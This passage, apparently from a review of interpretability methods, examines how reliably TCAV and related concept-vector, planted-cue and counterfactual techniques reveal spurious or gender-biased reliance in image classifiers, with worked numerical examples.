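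A later test found similar conflicts. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) computed the score of "dog" for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Dog breeds usually scored about 0.7 and most other classes about 0.5, as one would hope. But at several late layers the breeds did not stand out from other classes, which the paper attributes to poor vectors rather than to missing information about dogs.

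Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs at several layers. For the apron audit, this means choosing the layers in advance and reporting the results for all of them, including any that disagree. Agreement between layers would not rule out the kitchen problem, because the "female" vector is computed from the same photographs at every layer.

### Dependence on position

In a convolutional network, the common type of image classifier that includes ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, most layers arrange their activations in a grid. Each cell holds a list of numbers for one region of the picture. A CAV for such a layer has the same arrangement, so an auditor can measure how much weight it gives to each cell. If $v_{h,w,c}$ is the vector's entry for row $h$, column $w$ and position $c$ in that cell's list, the weight of the cell is:

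$$S_{h,w} = \sqrt{\sum_c v_{h,w,c}^2}$$

Nicolson and colleagues call these weights spatial norms. A cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the concept sensitivity, whatever its gradient.

When stripes appeared only on the left or only on the right of the example images, the concept vector's spatial norms were high on that side. In a network trained with a class for "striped triangles on the left", "stripes on the left" scored high for that class, while "stripes on the right" often scored no differently from random concepts. An auditor can therefore use examples with the concept in a chosen position to find out whether a network treats it differently in different places.

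Position can affect a score without anyone noticing. If the women in the auditor's photographs all stand near the centre, the "female" vector may miss a female cook at the edge of an apron picture, and it may respond to whatever usually fills the centre. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that vectors for "building" often depended on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

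Nicolson and colleagues advise auditors to plot the spatial norms and compare them with what they expect. They also flipped example pictures at random to try to remove a bias towards one side. For black borders around photographs of skin, flipping made the linear classifiers more accurate, but the norms remained lopsided.

### Separating two sets and describing their difference

Even well-chosen pictures can produce a misleading vector, because TCAV takes its direction from a linear classifier trained to separate the activations of the two sets of pictures. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde et al.) shows that the direction that best separates the sets can differ from the direction in which activations move when the concept appears.

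Suppose a layer has two activations. The first equals a photograph's brightness, plus 1 if the photograph shows a woman. The second equals the brightness alone.

| Brightness | With a woman | Without a woman |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 2) | (2, 2) |

At any brightness, adding a woman changes the activations by (1, 0), so this is the direction of the concept. But the first activation alone cannot separate the sets, because it is higher for a bright photograph without a woman than for a dark one with a woman. Subtracting the second activation from the first separates them, because the difference is always 1 with a woman and 0 without. The support vector machine finds the widest gap between the sets, so it returns (0.71, −0.71).

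The negative component of the support vector machine's vector, (0.71, −0.71), helps detect women by cancelling out brightness. It is unrelated to what women add to a picture, but it can reverse the TCAV score. Suppose the gradient of the apron logit is (1, 2) for every image. Adding a woman at the same brightness raises the logit by 1, but the sensitivity along the vector is 0.71 × 1 − 0.71 × 2 = −0.71, so the TCAV score is 0 when it should be 1.

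Pahde and colleagues propose a pattern-based CAV, which records how each activation varies with the concept label $t$:

$$v_{\text{pattern}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}$$

If $t$ is 1 for pictures with the concept and 0 for the others, this simplifies to the difference of means, which Wenkmann and Garreau recommended for its stability. In the example, the average activations are (2, 1) for pictures with a woman and (1, 1) for pictures without one, so the pattern-based CAV is (1, 0), the correct direction.

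To test this in real networks, Pahde and colleagues used pairs of pictures that were identical except for one concept. The change in activations between the two pictures gave them the true direction. In the network VGG16, the pattern-based vectors were closer to this direction than the linear classifiers' vectors were, at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. But the linear classifiers were better at detecting whether a picture contained the concept, so an auditor who chose between the two methods by accuracy would have picked the less faithful vector.

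Another experiment used networks trained on artificial birds, where one body part defined each class and the other parts varied at random. An accurate network had to use the defining part, so that part's score should be far from 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs gave the most extreme score possible in all three networks tested, while CAVs from the usual linear classifiers did so in only one.

#### What the pattern-based vector does not fix

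Brightness in the example above cancels out in the averages because it is equally common with and without women, but kitchens in the apron audit don't cancel out. Suppose 80% of the photographs of women show a kitchen, compared with 10% of those without women. With one activation for women and one for kitchens, the pattern-based CAV is (1, 0.7) before rescaling. An apron logit that depends only on kitchens would again give "female" a score of 1. A support vector machine would do better here and return (1, 0), because the activation for women is enough to separate the two sets.

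Evidence from real images is consistent with this weakness. Erogullari and colleagues found the overlap between beards and neckties in pattern-based vectors. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that adding example pictures barely improved the accuracy of these vectors. They suggest that a few counterexamples have little influence on an average.

### The choice of example pictures

Auditors often take their examples from a ready-made collection with concept labels, called a probe dataset. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters. For a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields, the researchers computed CAVs for 32 concepts from each of two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal.

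The linear classifiers worked well on new pictures from their own collection, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. The highest of five examples in the paper was 0.27, for "ceiling", and "rock" was slightly negative. For comparison, two random directions in a layer of 512 activations, the size used here, typically have a similarity of about ±0.04.

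Differences between the pictures in the two datasets partly explain the low similarity between their vectors. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. Pascal's bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Low similarity doesn't prove that either vector is useless, because linear classifiers also adapt to irrelevant differences such as brightness. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors rather than the TCAV scores, so their result doesn't show how often an auditor's conclusion would change.

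They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, and suggest measuring the resemblance by retraining only the network's final layer on each probe dataset to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained network matched 75.7% of the original predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so ADE20k seems the better choice for this network, although still far from ideal.

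#### The pictures without the concept

The comparison pictures can change a vector's meaning just as much. Nicolson and colleagues examined this in a melanoma classifier, using 70 example pictures for each sign that dermatologists look for. The linear classifiers were only 50–65% accurate when the comparison pictures were random skin pictures, but 60–75% accurate when they were pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the sign.

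However, some vectors with opposite meanings now resembled each other. "Regular blood vessels" had a positive similarity (0.11) only with "irregular blood vessels". Both vectors were computed against the same pictures without visible vessels, so each may have captured mainly the presence of vessels. Comparing regular vessels directly with irregular ones, as in relative TCAV, would isolate regularity better.

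The problem was not apparent from the scores. Many were consistent across layers, and irregular patterns counted towards melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set of vectors could produce meaningful scores for the medical signs.

### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

An explanation such as "the network recognises bathrooms by their toilets" implies that the network can recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training linear classifiers to detect concepts from a network's features. They measured success by normalised average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures that contain the concept above those that don't. The normalisation makes scores for rare and common concepts comparable.

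The median detection score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes that auditors use them to explain. In a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. Another concept-based method explained "bathroom" (43.3%) by toilets (39.9%), showers (18.8%), countertops (12.6%), bathtubs (11.1%) and screen doors (9.6%), all of which were harder to detect than the bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

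This advice may be too strict, because a network can combine several weak clues into a strong one. If five independent clues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. Some concepts also had just over ten example pictures, so a low result may reflect a shortage of examples. Still, if the linear classifier can hardly detect a concept, as with "female" in the transcript grader for spoken English, the concept's vector is poor.

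### Checks an auditor can run

The usual check is the linear classifier's accuracy on pictures that were not used to train it. Accuracy on the training pictures is not useful here. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used 100 pictures for each of 148 concepts, and the linear classifiers separated every training set perfectly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that the large number of activations makes it easy to find accidental patterns. In their experiments, Nicolson and colleagues concentrated on CAVs with at least 90% accuracy on new pictures.

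Even high accuracy on new pictures is a weak reason to trust a vector. For example, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect horses and collected 50 pictures without horses that it wrongly classified as containing them. They then trained a second classifier to separate these mistakes from ordinary pictures without horses. Across all the concepts, the second classifiers detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first, although their training pictures contained no examples of it. The two vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

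The mistaken pictures may have shared some real features with the concept, such as a cow's legs and coat, so the result doesn't mean that the vectors contained only background. A second test replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones, and accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Pattern-based CAVs did no better, falling from 80% to 54%. Cut-and-pasted pictures look odd, which may confuse the network for other reasons, but the size of the drop suggests that much of the original accuracy came from the backgrounds. The equivalent test in the apron audit is whether the "female" vector can still pick out women in offices and on beaches.

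A second, independent set of concept pictures makes that test easier. The auditor could collect pictures of women, mostly outdoors, from a different source and check whether the first vector detects them. Comparing the apron scores from the two sets is just as useful. If the score falls from 0.97 to about 0.5 with the new pictures, the kitchens are a likely explanation. Two sets from the same image search engine may share the same stereotypes, which would make them less independent. Manipulated examples can also distort concept scores, so it helps to know where the pictures came from.

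Balanced negatives deal with a known confounder more directly. The auditor can use photos of women as one set and photos of men as the other, with half of each set taken in kitchens. The average kitchen activation is then the same in both sets, and the pattern-based CAV changes from (1, 0.7) to (1, 0). The resulting score is for "female" relative to "male". Differences that were not balanced, such as age or clothing, remain in the vector.

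Cosine similarity to rival concepts can reveal some of these. For "apron", the rivals might include "kitchen", "cooking" and "long hair". A high similarity suggests that the vector partly represents the rival, but a low one is weak evidence that it doesn't, because most directions in a large layer are nearly orthogonal. TCAV also counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so even a small overlap with a rival can produce a high score. Suppose the "female" CAV is (0.995, 0.1), with a similarity of only 0.1 to "kitchen", and the apron logit has the gradient (0, 3) for every image. Each sensitivity is then 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the score is 1.

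Finally, the auditor can sort new pictures by their similarity to the vector, as Kim and colleagues did with stripes and neckties. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found the top-ranked pictures less effective at exposing spurious cues than maps of where in a picture the vector responds. The top pictures for "female" may show women in kitchens, which could happen whether the vector represents women or kitchens. The auditor learns more by including men in kitchens and women elsewhere and checking which group ranks higher.

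## Experiments with deliberately planted cues

Nobody knows exactly how much GoogLeNet uses gender to recognise aprons, so auditors cannot check a TCAV score for "female" against a correct answer. Researchers can instead test explanations on a network whose behaviour they know. They add an artificial cue, such as a word or a coloured square, to the training images of one class and confirm that the trained network relies on it. They then check whether an explanation points to the cue. They usually also train a second network without the cue, because a good explanation should not point to a cue that the network ignores.

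### Captions on photographs

For an experiment in their 2018 paper, Kim and colleagues wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different level of noise in the captions. With no noise, every captioned photograph of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. With 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being a random word instead, such as "rabbit".

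If the captions are always right, a network can learn to use the picture, the caption or both, and the training data do not determine which. Kim and colleagues therefore tested each network on photographs without captions. They concluded that a network had used the picture if its accuracy stayed high and that it had depended on the caption if its accuracy fell. For TCAV, they defined an "image" concept with photographs of the class and a "caption" concept with captioned photographs in which they had shuffled every pixel outside the caption.

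All four networks recognised cabs well without captions, and the image concept scored high for cabs in all four. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the image concept's score both rose with the level of noise. Kim and colleagues conclude that TCAV closely matches the truth.

The test was small, however. The results cover cabs and cucumbers but not zebras, and they appear as charts without a measure of agreement. The cab results are easy to match, since any method that always favoured pictures over captions would have got them right. Only the cucumber results are a harder test, and they cover just four networks, so even a perfect match in the networks' order would happen by chance one time in 24.

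Accuracy without captions is also only a rough guide to what a network relies on. A network might recognise 95% of cabs without a caption and still answer "cucumber" when someone writes that word under a cab. Kim and colleagues would have counted this network as using the picture. Adding the wrong caption to each photograph would have shown that it also relies on the caption.

### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

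*Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment that measured reliance more directly. The researchers, including Been Kim, who led the TCAV paper, trained networks on 12,282 hand X-rays to estimate a child's stage of development, on 5,778 knee X-rays to grade arthritis, and on photographs of ten dog breeds.

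They planted three cues: a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each cue appeared in only one class. For example, they pasted the tag onto every hand X-ray in the "pre-puberty" class. They trained five networks for each condition.

#### The spurious score

To confirm that a network relied on a cue, Adebayo and colleagues took images without the cue that the network had assigned to other classes. They added the cue and counted how many images switched to the cue's class:

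$$\text{spurious score} = \frac{\text{images that switch to the cue's class}}{\text{all images that receive the cue}}$$

Suppose a network assigns 400 hand X-rays to age groups other than pre-puberty. If 360 of them switch to "pre-puberty" when the researchers paste in the tag, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

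The spurious score directly measures reliance, but the cut-offs leave a wide gap. A network that switched its answer for 40% of the images would belong to neither group, although most people would call it badly biased.

#### Three comparisons

Adebayo and colleagues then compared the explanations in three ways, which correspond to different situations an auditor might face.

| Measure | What the researchers compare | What a close match means |
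|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | The spurious network's explanation of images with the cue, and the correct explanation | The explanation reveals the cue |
| Cause for concern | The spurious and normal networks' explanations of images without the cue | An auditor who doesn't know the cue gets no warning |
| False alarm | The spurious and normal networks' explanations of images with the cue | An auditor may suspect a normal network |

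Saliency maps were compared by visual similarity, on a scale where two random images score well below 0.1, a moderate likeness scores 0.5 to 0.7, and a strong one scores above 0.75. TCAV results were compared with a statistical test of whether two sets of concept scores differ.

### When the auditor tests for the cue

The concepts for the hand X-rays included the wrist, finger joints and forearm bones, which radiologists examine to judge a child's age. A radiologist marked these regions. Adebayo and colleagues used 325 images per concept and trained each linear classifier 100 times. They also tested the planted cues as concepts.

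TCAV detected the networks' reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur, even though the auditors knew about the blur and tested for it. Saliency maps also did worse on the blur. Their similarity to the correct map was 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag, depending on the method and the images, but only 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues may have missed the blur partly because they used linear classifiers to compute their CAVs. Pattern-based CAVs might have helped them find it. In *Navigating Neural Space*, one planted cue was extra brightness in 20% of the hand X-rays in one class. Like blur, this cue had no fixed location, and pattern-based CAVs followed its direction more closely than CAVs from linear classifiers did. However, that experiment did not test whether TCAV would have detected the cue.

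### When the auditor does not suspect the cue

An auditor who has never thought of hospital tags will test only the wrist, the finger joints and other medical concepts. Adebayo and colleagues found that scores for such concepts did not differ significantly between the spurious and normal networks, whichever cue they had planted, so the auditor would probably not learn from these scores that a network relied on the tag.

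There is a simple reason why TCAV might miss the difference. Let $t$ be an activation for the tag and $h$ one for the finger joints, and suppose two networks compute the pre-puberty logit as follows:

$$\text{normal network: } 3h \qquad\qquad \text{spurious network: } h + 5t$$

With a CAV that points along $h$, the sensitivity to finger joints is 3 in the normal network and 1 in the spurious one. Both are positive for every image, so "finger joints" has a TCAV score of 1 in both networks. A score that kept magnitudes would be two thirds lower in the spurious network, but an auditor with only that network would not know that the sensitivity should have been 3.

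*Hide and Seek* (2026) tested many degrees of reliance instead of two extremes. Tokas, Nair and colleagues pasted a block of solid colour into the training images, with a different colour for each class. They varied the share of images with a block from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained a separate network at each of the 11 rates. They used two datasets, one of celebrity faces and one of everyday scenes. The more a network relied on the block, the more accuracy it lost on images without one.

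Tokas and colleagues then scored ordinary concepts, 26 for the faces and 103 for the scenes. As a network relies more on the block, these concepts should matter less. The average TCAV score did not follow this pattern. Its correlation with the accuracy gap was 0.27 for faces and −0.42 for scenes, neither statistically significant. The researchers' own method hides the part of an image that shows a concept and records the change in the predicted probability. Its correlations with the gap were 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for scenes.

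With 11 networks, a correlation has to be at least about 0.6 to be significant, so this experiment could have missed a weak relationship. The averaging may also have biased the result against TCAV. When a concept stops mattering, its score should move towards the neutral value of 0.5, so the score should rise if the concept used to count against the class. If the researchers averaged the scores without first subtracting 0.5, these rises would have cancelled out some of the falls. Still, the result agrees with Adebayo and colleagues' findings, and an auditor should not expect the TCAV scores of proper concepts to reveal reliance on an improper one.

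### False alarms

An explanation is of little use if it highlights the tag whether or not the network relies on that tag. The saliency maps nearly did this. The table shows how closely they matched a map that marks only the tag, with the range across four saliency methods.

| Images | Networks that relied on the tag | Normal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
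| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

For dogs, the plain gradient, the simplest method, matched the tag slightly better in the normal networks (0.76) than in those that relied on it (0.71). An auditor who saw the tag highlighted in one of these maps would have learned almost nothing about whether the network relied on it.

Some of these alarms may reflect a real but small effect. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes an emotion classifier trained on recordings with planted coughs. The explanations located the coughs well, with an AUC of 0.92. In the example shown, a classifier trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some weight. The paper calls this reasonable, since that classifier's training data probably contained very few coughs and its scores may really have changed a little. Similarly, a "normal" network in the tag experiment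 could change its answer for up to 10% of images.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than saliency maps, because their tests indicated that the normal networks did not rely on the cues. This conclusion is hard to check because, in their summary of the tag results, the normal and spurious networks do not differ significantly on the false-alarm measure. By their own definition, a close match between the two is a sign of false alarms.

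Other evidence is less favourable to TCAV. Pfau and colleagues, as described earlier, found that the standard significance test accepted every unrelated concept they tried. Rahman and colleagues trained a skin-lesion classifier on shuffled melanoma labels, so it had no real diagnosis to learn. Its largest TCAV effect was still 83% of the typical figure for real melanoma classifiers, above the 25% limit they had set in advance. The classifier's logits hardly varied between images, but the TCAV score did not reflect this because it ignores magnitudes.

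### Do explanations contain hidden warnings?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, challenged the pessimistic conclusion about unknown cues. They argued that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret and use different units for different kinds of explanation. To demonstrate the problem, they created a saliency method that produces only random noise. It scored 0.965 for known-cue detection, compared with 1.000 for an ideal method.

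Their alternative is to train a separate classifier, which can be called a detector, to look at an explanation and guess whether it came from a network that relies on a planted cue. The Explainer Divergence Score is the detector's accuracy. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the random-noise method scored 0.51. The procedure works as follows:

1. Train 100 networks that rely on the cue and 100 that do not.
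2. Use explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train the detector.
3. Test the detector on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind.

Cardozo and colleagues used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cue they planted was a small square, a vertical stripe, or noise across the whole image. The hardest test used images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class it was attached to. The table gives the detector's accuracy on these images, with the range across the three cues.

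| Explanation given to the detector | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 59–69% | 98–100% |
| Most influential training images | 71–86% | 62–84% |
| Concept extraction | 58–65% | 56–64% |

All of these are better than guessing, so the explanations contained some information about a cue that was not in the picture. The saliency maps for 3dshapes revealed the cue almost every time, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in them that would have alerted a person.

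The two papers are compatible. Adebayo and colleagues showed that the explanations of the two kinds of network look alike, and Cardozo and colleagues showed that a trained detector can still tell them apart. But the detector was trained on 140 networks whose reliance on that same cue was already known, and an auditor looking for an unknown cue has no such networks. A fairer test for unknown cues would be to train the detector on networks with a planted square and test it on networks with a planted stripe.

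The results are also weak evidence about TCAV, because Cardozo and colleagues used a different concept method. Theirs identifies the concepts present in a network's activations, so it measures encoding rather than sensitivity. It did worst overall in most of their tests, but was more useful when the cue was in the image, with 59–86% accuracy on images from the cue's own class.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) describes a newer method that does not need a collection of networks. It applies to classifiers that use both an image and a text. The method estimates how much each prediction depends on the image, the text and the two together, and flags predictions with an unusual mixture. In a dataset of medical images with reports, the text was the main influence for 72% of inputs. After the researchers planted a hospital marker, the image was the main influence for 78%. With a fairly loose threshold,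 the method flagged 81% of the predictions that depended on a planted text cue. It also wrongly flagged 4.4% of ordinary inputs in one dataset and 6.7% in the other.

The method can find a cue that the auditor hasn't named in advance, but only if the cue is rare. It looks for predictions that differ from the classifier's usual ones, so it could easily miss a stereotype that affects a large share of everyday inputs.

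### How far artificial cues resemble stereotypes

Unlike a hospital tag, which looks much the same in every X-ray, gender shows in faces, hair, clothes and posture, and no single patch contains it. The blur, the cue that TCAV missed, is a closer match to gender because it also has no fixed shape or position. Newer experiments also suggest that the kind of cue matters. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tests training methods that steer networks away from planted patches, backgrounds and colours. The methods worked most clearly on patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, and less reliably on colours. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, planted cues of varying complexity and found that an automatic tool for grouping images by cue struggled with the complex ones.

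Planted cues are also far more informative than most stereotypes. Suppose 75% of apron photographs and 50% of all other photographs show a woman. Seeing a woman multiplies the odds of "apron" by 0.75/0.50 = 1.5. If the chance of an apron is 10% based on the rest of the picture, seeing a woman raises it to about 14%. A tag that appears on every image of a class and on 1% of other images would multiply the odds by 100 and raise the chance from 10% to about 92%.

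A network that learned exactly this association between women and aprons would change its answer only for borderline pictures. Its spurious score could easily be below 0.1, which would place it among Adebayo and colleagues' normal networks. Their results therefore do not show whether TCAV can detect a bias of ordinary strength. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* provides some evidence that strength matters. With planted backgrounds and colours, networks relied mostly on the object itself when the correlation was low, and increasingly on the cue as the correlation rose.

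Researchers can also add a tag without changing anything else in the picture, which avoids the confounding that makes real audits difficult. In photographs of aprons, for example, women appear alongside kitchens, cooking and particular clothes, so the effects of these cues on a classifier are hard to separate.

Experiments with planted cues may make TCAV look worse than it is in practice for gender and race. Auditors already suspect these concepts, so they know what to test for, as does someone who knows about the tag. The failure with unknown cues matters more for associations that nobody would think to test, such as the one Stock and Cisse noticed between street lamps against a blue sky and the class "traffic light".

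Tokas and colleagues also tested concepts closer to social ones. They trained three networks to label celebrity photographs as "male" or "attractive", then blacked out features such as a smile and recorded how the predictions changed. These changes had a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.32 with the TCAV scores. However, blacking out a mouth hides more than a smile, and the researchers acknowledge that this test resembles their own method.

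Rahman and colleagues argue that artificial signals cannot show whether a method finds the medical signs a classifier really uses, so their control classifiers, described earlier, detect real signs in skin lesions. Auditors could do the same for stereotypes. They could train one network on photographs in which women wear 90% of the aprons and another on photographs in which women and men wear them equally often, with the same share of kitchens in both sets. They would still need to measure how much each network relies on gender, since the cab networks used the picture even when every caption was correct. If the "female" score were clearly higher in the network that relied more on gender, a high score in GoogLeNet would be more convincing.

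## Changing the concept and watching the prediction

The most direct test of reliance is to change the concept in the input and see whether the output changes. Planted-cue experiments do this with tags and stripes, which are easy to paste into a picture. Gender and hair colour are much harder to change without changing anything else. Some researchers therefore generate a second version of each picture with the concept changed, while others remove the concept from the network's activations instead.

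### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the quantity that such a test should measure. For a concept $C$ and a classifier that gives picture $x$ the probability $f(x)$ of belonging to some class:

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures, and $do(C = 1)$ means that someone puts the concept into the picture rather than selecting pictures that already contain it. The effect ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 if the concept makes no difference on average.

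Suppose an auditor wants to know how much "male" matters to the class "doctor". Goyal and colleagues describe the ideal test, which replaces each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position. If the swap lowers the classifier's probability of "doctor" from 0.9 to 0.8 in one picture and from 0.7 to 0.4 in another, the differences are 0.1 and 0.3, and their average, the causal concept effect (CaCE), is 0.2.

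Comparing ordinary photographs of men and women would not isolate the effect of gender on the prediction, because the men might appear in hospitals more often. A classifier that responded only to hospitals would then give the men higher probabilities. The ideal test changes the person's gender and keeps the hospital the same, so this classifier's prediction would not change.

An auditor who tries to change only gender must still decide whether to change traits associated with it, such as hair length. If the classifier responds to long hair, replacing the man with a short-haired woman may not change the output, while replacing him with a long-haired woman may. Both tests are reasonable, so the auditor has to report what changed along with gender.

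Like a neutral TCAV score, a CaCE of 0 can hide effects that cancel out. For instance, being male might raise the probability in pictures of operating theatres and lower it equally in pictures of children's wards. Reporting the effect for each kind of picture would reveal this.

### How TCAV compares with the true effect

Goyal and colleagues started with pictures of a single coloured bar, which they could recolour without changing anything else. They made datasets that differed in how strongly the bar's colour correlated with its orientation, and trained a network on each to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. They then measured how each network's output changed when they recoloured the test bars.

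The researchers ran two similar tests on photographs. In one, a network had to tell bathrooms from showers, and the cue was an object they pasted into the scene. In the other, a network had to tell women from men, and the cue was blond hair. They could not calculate the true effect of blond hair, so they estimated it with StarGAN, an existing image generator that changes hair colour realistically.

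In the table, "60/40" means the cue appears in 60% of the training pictures of the first class (horizontal bars, bathrooms or women) and 40% of those of the second class. The fourth column gives estimates from the researchers' own generator.

| Cue | Split | True effect (StarGAN estimate for hair) | Estimate from generated images | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60/40 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
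| Red bar | 99/50 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 99/1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60/40 | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.723 |
| Pasted object | 99/50 | 0.328 | 0.31 | 0.944 |
| Pasted object | 99/1 | 0.694 | 0.651 | 1.00 |
| Blond hair | 60/40 | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.755 |
| Blond hair | 99/50 | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.953 |
| Blond hair | 99/1 | 0.523 | 0.585 | 1.00 |

The two measures use different scales, with TCAV neutral at 0.5 and the causal effect at 0, so a TCAV score of 1.00 next to an effect of 0.58 is not necessarily wrong. The score means that a small step towards "red" raises the logit for every picture in the class, which may be true. The TCAV score of 0.755 for blond hair may also have the right direction, since the estimated effect is slightly above zero.

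The first row shows a clearer error, because the network did not use colour and the score should have been close to 0.5. In another version, 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red. The network still did not use colour, but TCAV gave the highest possible score, 1.0.

The scores are also poor predictors of the size of an effect. Scores between 0.72 and 0.76 correspond to effects of 0.00, 0.05 and 0.13, and scores between 0.94 and 0.96 correspond to effects from 0.18 to 0.39.

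Goyal and colleagues also subtracted the average output for pictures without the cue from the average for pictures with it. For the 60/40 bars the difference was 0.21, about what we would expect from a network that ignores colour. If the classes are equally large, 60% of red bars are horizontal and 40% of the other bars are. A network that always answered correctly would therefore show a difference of 0.2.

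#### One face

The same calculation works for a single picture. Goyal and colleagues trained a network on faces in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. For one person with glasses, the network gave "woman" a probability of 0.88. For a generated version of the same face without glasses, it gave 0.40. The effect of the glasses on this prediction is:

$$0.88 - 0.40 = 0.48$$

Removing the glasses changed the answer from "woman" to "man". With a network trained on a 60/40 split, removing the glasses from another face lowered the probability only from 0.94 to 0.92.

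#### Why the planted-cue experiments found fewer false alarms

These results seem to conflict with those of Adebayo and colleagues, who concluded from their planted-cue experiments that TCAV raises few false alarms. The difference comes from the training data. Adebayo and colleagues trained their normal networks on images in which the cue was not correlated with the class, while the network trained on the coloured bars ignored a cue that was.

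The association can enter the CAV, as it did with women and kitchens. In the 60/40 data, red bars are horizontal more often than other bars are, so the CAV for "red" can point slightly towards "horizontal". That slight tilt is enough for a score of 1 if the logit rises only with "horizontal".

Audits for stereotypes usually resemble the case of the coloured bars. An auditor tests "female" for the class "apron" because women and aprons often appear together, so the low rate of false alarms in the planted-cue experiments is not very reassuring.

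### Making the second picture

Goyal and colleagues generated their images with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. An encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns the list back into a picture. The decoder also receives the class and the concept as separate labels, so the list mainly has to describe everything else, such as pose and lighting. To create a counterfactual image, which shows the same scene with the concept changed, they encoded a photograph, switched the concept label from "blond" to "not blond", and decoded the list with the new label.

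They measured the effect in two ways. The first compares two generated pictures that differ only in the concept label, and it produced the estimates in the table. The second compares the original picture with a generated counterfactual. For the bars, the second method gave 0.30 when the true effect was 0.58, and 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39. One possible reason is that a generated picture also differs from the original in other ways, such as sharpness, while two generated pictures have the same flaws.

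#### When the generator changes too much

The generator learns from photographs, so it can pick up the same associations as the classifier. Suppose most male doctors in its training data wear white coats and most female doctors wear scrubs. When the auditor switches the label from "male" to "female", the generator may also remove the coat. If a coat raises the probability of "doctor" by 0.3 and the generator removes it from half the pictures, "male" appears to have an average effect of 0.15 even if the classifier ignores gender.

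Features other than gender can considerably distort measurements of gender bias. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) reports that altering the objects, colours, lighting or backgrounds in test pictures changed the bias scores of models that process images and text. Altering objects had a larger effect than altering colour or lighting. If a generator changes a doctor's gender and also replaces the stethoscope, the measured effect of gender could be badly wrong.

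#### Two control tests

Goyal and colleagues propose two tests of the generator. The first treats the class itself as the concept, so changing the concept must affect the prediction. They used coloured handwritten digits and measured the average absolute change across the ten class probabilities. If the generator turns a 3 into an 8 and the classifier changes its answer completely, one probability falls by 1 and another rises by 1, so the largest possible average is 2/10 = 0.2. They observed 0.152.

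The second test checks that a meaningless label has no effect on the prediction. Each digit received such a label at random, and the generator was trained with it. Switching the label changed the predicted probabilities by only 0.003 on average.

Goyal and colleagues point out that passing these tests does not prove an estimate correct, although failing one suggests that it is badly wrong. A generator that removed coats along with men could pass both tests. It could pass the random-label test because the random label is unrelated to anything else in the pictures, so the generator can't learn a false association from it. A stricter test would use a concept that is correlated with the class in the training data but ignored by the classifier, like colour in the 60/40 bars.

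### Audits of skin-lesion classifiers with generated images

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audited five classifiers that assess skin lesions. Two came from consumer smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The researchers extracted these two models from the apps' Android installation files, so they could examine them without the companies' help.

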